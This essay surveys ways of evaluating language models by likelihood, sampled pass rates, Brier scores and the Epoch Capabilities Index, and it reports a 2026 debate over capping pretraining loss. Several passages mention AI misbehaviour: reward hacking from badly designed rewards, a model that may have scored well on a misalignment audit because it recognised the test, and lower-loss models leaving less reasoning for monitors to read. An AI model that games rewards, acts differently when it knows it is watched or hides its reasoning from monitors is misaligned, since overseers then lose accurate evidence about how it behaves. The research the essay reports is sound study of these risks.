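Here $x$ is the question, $r$ a reasoning text and $a$ the correct answer. Suppose that the model reasons correctly 80% of the time and then gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99. The other 20% of the time it reasons incorrectly and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.001. The overall probability of the correct answer is about 0.79, even if the model would give it only 0.05 without reasoning.

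Evaluators can't sum over every possible reasoning text, so they sample some and average the probability of the correct answer across them. They must average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. In the example, this gives a loss of 0.23, while averaging the losses gives 1.39 because the failed attempts dominate that average. After long reasoning, the answer is usually almost settled, so the correct answer's probability is close to 0 or 1. Evaluators can then check whether each sampled answer is correct, and the average becomes a pass rate, the fraction of samples that are correct.

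The same approach solves the problem of wording. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, define the probability of an answer as the sum over every text that expresses it:

$$\pi(a) = \sum_{z:\,B(z) = a} P(z \mid x)$$

The function $B$ turns a full response $z$ into a short answer, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer. A second language model served as $B$. A model's confidence was measured by sampling several responses and calculating the share that gave the most common answer.

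Base models were well calibrated by this measure when they answered in a word or a sentence. Post-trained models weren't reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted this pattern. They argue that pretraining removes any miscalibration that is easy to correct. To correct overconfidence in "Paris", a model has to adjust the probabilities for its first token, which it can do only if its internal state already reflects how likely it is to end up at "Paris". When the answer depends on a long calculation, its internal state doesn't contain that information yet. They have proved only parts of this argument, but the experiments fit it.

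A pass rate from many samples keeps some of the detail that a single right-or-wrong score loses. Say model X always solves half the questions on a test and never solves the other half, while model Y solves every question 5% of the time. With one attempt per question, X scores 50% and Y scores 5%. With 50 attempts per question, X still solves half of them, but Y solves 92% at least once. The 50-attempt score is the relevant one if a program can check the answers and pick out a correct one, and the one-attempt score is relevant if the user sees a single reply.

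The main cost is the number of samples. If the true pass rate is $p$, then keeping the standard error to a tenth of $p$ takes about

$$n = \frac{100\,(1-p)}{p}$$

samples. That is 100 samples when $p$ is 0.5, 9,900 when it is 0.01 and about a million when it is 0.0001. Each sample may be thousands of tokens long. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of failing all of the first 100, so on very hard problems pass rates of zero hide progress just as exact match does. Likelihood can tell one in a thousand from one in a million with a single pass over the text, if there is a suitable text to score.

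An average pass rate is also a linear score, so a model that is right 60% of the time on every question can raise its pass rate to 100% by always giving its most common answer. Part of the gain from post-training may come from this sharpening, which helps users without adding solutions the model couldn't already produce.

### When the developer shows no probabilities

Anyone can read the probabilities of a model with downloadable weights, but for other models the developer decides whether to provide them. In 2023 OpenAI removed the option to get the log-probability of any chosen token from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Of the commercial models in *MORABLES*, only GPT-4o still returned any log-probabilities. Those models are now old, so the comparison doesn't show what each company offers in late 2026. But leading models now reason before they answer, so an evaluator would have to sample their reasoning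 even with access to token probabilities.

A list of the 20 most probable tokens, like GPT-4o's, is enough for many multiple-choice tests with lettered answers, since the letters were nearly always on the list in *MORABLES*. A token missing from the list can't be more probable than the last one listed, so if that last token has a probability of 0.001, the missing token has a loss of at least 6.9. But the list covers only the tokens that could come next in the model's own reply. It can't give the likelihood of a long reference answer unless the developer also lets the evaluator put that answer into the reply.

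If no probabilities are available, an evaluator can ask the model how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than the token probabilities of instruction-tuned models, but it depends on how the question is phrased. The other option is to ask the same question repeatedly and estimate the model's confidence from its answers.

### A proper score from two samples

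Two sampled answers are enough to estimate a strictly proper score. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) needed such a score in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* because their model has no softmax. It predicts several tokens at once as a list of numbers, which another network turns back into text. One can sample from the model but can't calculate the probability of a given text.

They used the Brier score in a form where higher is better:

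$$\text{Brier}(P, y) = 2P(y) - \sum_x P(x)^2$$

This is one minus the usual Brier score, where $P$ is the model's distribution and $y$ is what came next. The first term raises the score as the probability of $y$ increases, and the second lowers it as $P$ becomes more concentrated. Without the second term, this would be the linear score, which is improper.

Both terms have a simple meaning in terms of samples. $P(y)$ is the chance that a sample equals $y$. The sum of squares is the chance that two independent samples, $x_1$ and $x_2$, equal each other, because both are $x$ with probability $P(x)^2$. An unbiased estimate is therefore

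$$\mathbf{1}[x_1 = y] + \mathbf{1}[x_2 = y] - \mathbf{1}[x_1 = x_2]$$

where each bracket counts 1 if it is true and 0 if not. The estimate is 1 if at least one sample is right, 0 if both are wrong in different ways, and −1 if both are wrong in the same way.

Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 0.6 and two wrong tokens probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. If we sample twice, at least one sample is right 84% of the time, and both are the same wrong token 10% of the time. The average estimate is therefore 0.84 − 0.10 = 0.74. The formula gives the same value, since 1.2 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.74.

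To see that the score is strictly proper, let $Q$ be the true distribution of the next token. The expected score is

$$2\sum_x Q(x)P(x) - \sum_x P(x)^2 = \sum_x Q(x)^2 - \sum_x \bigl(P(x) - Q(x)\bigr)^2$$

The model can't change the first sum on the right, and the second is zero only when $P$ equals $Q$.

The log score has no unbiased estimator that uses a fixed number of samples. The expected value of anything computed from a fixed number of samples is a polynomial in the model's probabilities, and a logarithm isn't a polynomial. The Brier score is a polynomial of degree two, so two samples are enough to estimate it without bias.

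Shao and colleagues calculated the score for sequences of one, two, three and four tokens. Their final measure, BrierLM, is 100 times the geometric mean of the four scores. They compared it with the ordinary loss of conventional models at many points during training and found a correlation of −0.966, so BrierLM rose almost in a straight line as the loss fell. They describe BrierLM as having an unbiased estimator, but only the four separate scores have one. The bias in the geometric mean should be negligible on a large text.

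The strong correlation may not hold for every kind of model, because the Brier score barely changes when a very small probability gets even smaller. If the correct token's probability falls from 0.001 to 0.000001, the loss rises by 6.9, but the Brier score drops by only about 0.002. Two models that differ mainly in such cases, as post-trained models can, would have similar BrierLM scores but very different losses.

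The estimator doesn't require single-token answers, so an evaluator could apply it to the final answers of a closed reasoning model. With $k$ samples, averaging over all pairs works best. If 10 attempts produce the right answer six times, one wrong answer three times and another once, then 36 of the 90 ordered pairs of attempts have matching answers, and the estimate is 2 × 0.6 − 36/90 = 0.80. The evaluator has to recognise when two wrong answers are the same, which an ordinary grader doesn't check. Unlike a pass rate, the score distinguishes a model that keeps making the same mistake from one whose wrong answers vary.

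### What written answers can miss

Linguists have a reason to use probabilities even when a model can write out its answer. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, point out that a question about language tests two abilities at once. To find out whether a model has learned that "the keys to the cabinet" takes a plural verb, a researcher can compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" after those words. Asking the model which word is likely to come next also tests whether it can answer questions about sentences.

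They compared the two methods on three versions of Flan-T5 and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. In one task, the models had to choose between "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". In others, they had to pick the grammatical sentence from pairs like "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Direct probabilities nearly always did at least as well as questions. The exceptions included the GPT-3.5 models on the archer task. The further a question was from plain next-word prediction, the less its results agreed with those from direct probabilities.

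Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about grammar doesn't prove that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge. They compare this to linguists' distinction between competence (what a speaker knows) and performance (what the speaker does on a given occasion). They tested models that are now old, gave no examples in the prompts, and couldn't include chatbots such as GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities. Current models are much better at answering questions, so the gap is probably smaller now.

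*Represented but misread* (2026) measured how well open models' answers about texts distinguished one kind of case from another, before and after post-training. On average, the answers did this less well after post-training. Six of 18 comparisons showed a clear decline, but three of those six didn't hold up when the prompt changed, so a good part of the effect depends on the prompt.

Direct probabilities have their own confounder, the message a sentence conveys. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give an example in which GPT-2 assigned a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. Some critics argue that probability doesn't reflect grammar because no threshold separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical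 ones. Hu and colleagues reply that no such threshold should exist, because a sentence's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar. Comparing two sentences with nearly the same message largely cancels the message's effect. The paper's predictions held on 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese.

The same reasoning explains why "whirlpool bath" scored lower than "puddle". The two options differ both in how common they are and in whether they answer the question, so their probabilities reflect both differences. Exam writers can rarely choose answer options that differ in only one respect, as linguists can with sentence pairs.

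## Comparing frontier models by pretraining loss

In late 2026, leading developers began to argue about whether to base limits on AI development on likelihood. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models by log-perplexity, the mean loss per token, and agree on common limits based partly on it. His figures average the loss over every token of a text that the models did not train on, whereas most of the cases so far scored answers to questions. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that loss misses much of what makes current models capable.

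### The argument from compression

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, writes that most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large dataset. A compressor is equivalent to a predictor. An ideal code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token to which the model gave probability $p$, so better predictions make a shorter file. On this view, a model that compresses text better has found more of the regularities behind it, including some that nobody thought to test.

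Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that log-perplexity measures prediction rather than success at tasks, but is struck by how well it still correlates with how models seem to perform in practice.

The table shows Pachocki's figures as reported in KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The last two columns convert them, assuming natural logarithms.

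| Model | Log-perplexity | Bits per token | Geometric mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 1.31 | 0.40 |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.47 |
| Pachocki's next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 0.98 to 1.01 | 0.50 to 0.51 |

These small differences in loss compound because they apply to every token. Lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a typical 100-token passage about three million times as likely.

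Pachocki links each level of loss to new abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could reason usefully in writing. Soon after OpenAI switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He expects more transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know which ones. This pattern suggests that loss tracks important abilities, but newer models also had different post-training, so loss alone may not explain the mathematical results.

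The test text comes from OpenAI's own source code, a choice that predates the proposal. The notes *GPT 4.5* quote members of the team behind that model, who called the company's codebase their best held-out text because they knew it wasn't public. They joked that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code). Using private code protects against models that have memorised the test, but outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

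The average loss over a text doesn't show which tokens improved. If 1% of the tokens in a program require a real decision, and a new model cuts the loss on those from 5 to 1, the average falls by 0.04. Another model could get the same improvement by learning a company's formatting habits and lowering the loss on every token by 0.04.

Pachocki prefers loss to ordinary benchmarks partly because models quickly reach top scores on those, while loss has stayed useful for years. He proposes limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor models, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. The next limit would then apply.

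His urgency comes from the recent pace. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. An unreleased OpenAI model from November was already at 0.732, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on both companies' figures. If the faster pace continued, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months.

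Pachocki concedes that comparing models by loss has several weaknesses. Each developer measures loss on its own data, and loss doesn't show what a model can do in practice. Written reasoning, for example, has improved models dramatically without lowering their perplexity. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, but nobody knows where it is. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.60, but only 17% if it were 0.30.

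### What a capability index measures

Kaplan compared loss with a score built from benchmark results. The original version of this score is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The ECI combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, so researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a statistical model much like those that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together. A model gets a high value if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. A common formula for this is

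$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $a_b$ is how sharply scores on it rise with capability. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an $a_b$ of 0.1, models at 130, 140 and 150 would score 27%, 50% and 73%.

The index counts as an accuracy measure because it depends on whether finished models get tasks right, not on the probability they give to a reference text. Its units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best scores have risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The estimates are somewhat noisy. For example, the public score for OpenAI's o3 is 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5.

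Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, it draws on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

### Equal loss, unequal scores

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent tool for research, such as forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. By 机器之心's account, he also considers it a much better guide to capability than the amount of training compute, because better algorithms now drive most of the progress. This matters for regulation because laws in California and New York identify frontier models by a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning but not as the sole basis for a limit.

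His main objection is that loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. The table shows the figures that 机器之心 reports from his post. The two companies' losses are on different scales, so they can be compared only within each company.

| Model | Company's own loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
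| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. At 14 points a year, that is more than a year and a half of progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 10.5 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the same loss.

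GPT-4.5 has a lower pretraining loss than o3, but o3 scores 12 points higher. A limit of 0.89 on the loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Unlike GPT-4.5, o3 reasons at length before answering. GPT-4o doesn't, and GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher. The table therefore shows that a different kind of post-training can matter more than a lower loss, but not that a lower loss is useless.

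In the earlier cases, both metrics usually came from the same model, but here the loss comes from the base model and the index from the finished model, after all later training. Measuring the finished model's loss on the same text wouldn't solve the problem, because post-training can make a model's probabilities worse as its answers improve.

Kaplan also worries about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. A developer near a limit could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or let the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. Each could worsen the measured loss without harming the final product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer loses almost nothing from a bad figure. A bad score on a capability index would require the developer to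 sell a worse product or lie about it.

A limit on loss might also push developers towards smaller base models with more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to chase scores. He cites an automated audit of four models that went through post-training together as evidence that stronger base models might be safer. The scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which has the strongest base model.

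Four models are not much evidence, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well because it recognised the audit. Lower loss also carries a risk. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan responds that the monitoring models will get stronger too.

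### How fast models improve at a fixed loss

Kaplan's examples show that models can improve without a lower loss, but not how much of their overall progress comes that way. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this for models that anyone can download. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with a known ECI score and an available base model, released between January 2025 and July 2026. They had between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. He then fitted

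$$\text{ECI} = a - b\,\ell + c\,t$$

where $\ell$ is the base model's log-perplexity, adjusted so that it doesn't depend on the tokenizer, and $t$ is the finished model's release date in years. The constants $b$ and $c$ separate improvement that goes with a lower loss from improvement that goes with a later date.

The estimate of $c$ was 6.9, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. This means that if two of these models had equally good base models, the formula would predict a score 6.9 points higher for one released a year later. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so the fixed-loss rate was 52% of the total, with an interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov concludes that, if the result holds more widely, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

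The formula fits well, and loss and release date together account for 90% of the variation in the scores ($R^2 = 0.90$). The share due to loss alone can be estimated only roughly, because loss tends to fall over time and the fit uses just 19 models.

The release date also reflects everything else that changed over time, including better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and any leakage of benchmark questions into training data. If log-perplexity is an imperfect measure of a base model's quality, the date's estimated effect will also tend to include some improvement that came from better pretraining. The 6.9 points would then overestimate what post-training adds.

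The 52% may not apply to closed models. From o1 in December 2024 to o3 in April 2025, OpenAI's models gained 6.5 points on Anthropic's index, or about 20 points a year, with almost no change in loss. From June 2024 to February 2025, Claude Sonnet improved at about 16 points a year with no change in loss. But these rates come from a few models, on a different version of the index and at a time when reinforcement learning for reasoning was new. Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the jump that came with the change from ordinary chat models to reasoning models.

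Open developers can also learn from the outputs of stronger closed models, which the leading developer can't do. If pretraining were capped, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning. That could raise the fixed-loss rate, though a fixed base model might also make further gains harder to find. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Ivanov writes that he isn't sure how likely the trend is to carry over, especially under a cap.

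### Different tokens and different text

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's loss of 0.279 is much lower than GPT-4o's 0.904, but the gap alone does not show that Claude is the better model. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. In *Anthropic の研究*, oaoage (2026) adds that both companies use their own code as the test text. If one company divided its total loss by tokens and the other by bytes, and a token averaged a little over three bytes, two equally good models could show a gap this large.

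The units also affect the slopes, since dividing every loss by three divides the yearly fall by three. The ratio of a later slope to an earlier one doesn't depend on the units, so it is safer to compare. Based on the figures in 机器之心's report, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, then by about 0.043 a year between Mythos Preview and an internal model in November. Its pace roughly doubled, and OpenAI's increased sevenfold. But the Anthropic calculation uses only three models, while Cotra and colleagues fitted lines to all of OpenAI's models except the unreleased one.

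Even figures from one company may not be fully comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it can split the same text into fewer tokens. If it uses 5% fewer for OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's 0.904 would correspond to 0.859 on GPT-4's tokens, and the improvement would be about 0.05, though it appears to be less than 0.01. Using bits per byte or Ivanov's adjusted log-perplexity would remove this problem.

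The choice of text is harder to correct for. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be an artefact of measurement. One criticism is that recent models have trained with more emphasis on code. If so, a model might predict OpenAI's code much better without predicting other text much better. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artefact but notes that OpenAI's test set is small.

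Ivanov tested whether the kind of text affected his result. He measured the open models on three mixtures of web text, code and miscellaneous material, all newer than anything the models had trained on. The three measurements correlated strongly and the 52% figure barely changed, though single datasets didn't always agree as well. The agreement between mixtures makes the criticism less worrying, but it can't rule out an effect on OpenAI's curve, because OpenAI's mixture of training text may have changed in ways the open models' mixtures did not. OpenAI could settle much of the question by publishing the same curve for a second kind of text.

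A shared test set would make losses easier to compare, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could make one fairly easily. If every developer reported bits per byte on it, differences in tokenization and test text would no longer matter much. The text would have to stay secret so that developers couldn't train on it. Even with a perfect test set, though, a developer could still make a model's loss look worse than it needs to be.

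Both Ivanov and Larsen et al. describe a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite on any text with that letter. It could still be extremely capable, since hardly any task depends on Z. An auditor would notice this immediately, and a softmax never gives an exact zero, but milder versions would also inflate the loss. If a developer lowered the probability of 1% of the tokens in the test text by a factor of about three million, the mean loss would rise by 0.15, enough to take a model from 0.76 to GPT-4's level of 0.91. Top-one accuracy on the text would fall by at most one percentage point.

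Larsen and colleagues suggest that an auditor could look for this by reading the training code and data, or by briefly training the model further to see whether its loss drops quickly. They also warn that it may be unclear what counts as cheating. A developer could have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in gaps, which might make it worse at ordinary next-token prediction. Some designs don't provide a likelihood at all, and Shao and colleagues had to estimate a Brier score from samples for one of these.

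The published curves still have some use. Mowshowitz argues that it is fine at first if nobody can compare the numbers across companies, because the change in loss between models in the same family matters most. A developer that keeps the text, tokens and method fixed can learn a good deal from its own trend, provided it has no reason to distort the figures. OpenAI's curve seems to show a real change in the company's pretraining in 2026, starting with GPT-5.3.

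A trend in loss can leave out much of a developer's progress. On the same curve, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although they came out almost three years apart, and Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning. OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026, but according to 机器之心's summary of METR's analysis, its ECI scores did not accelerate nearly as much.
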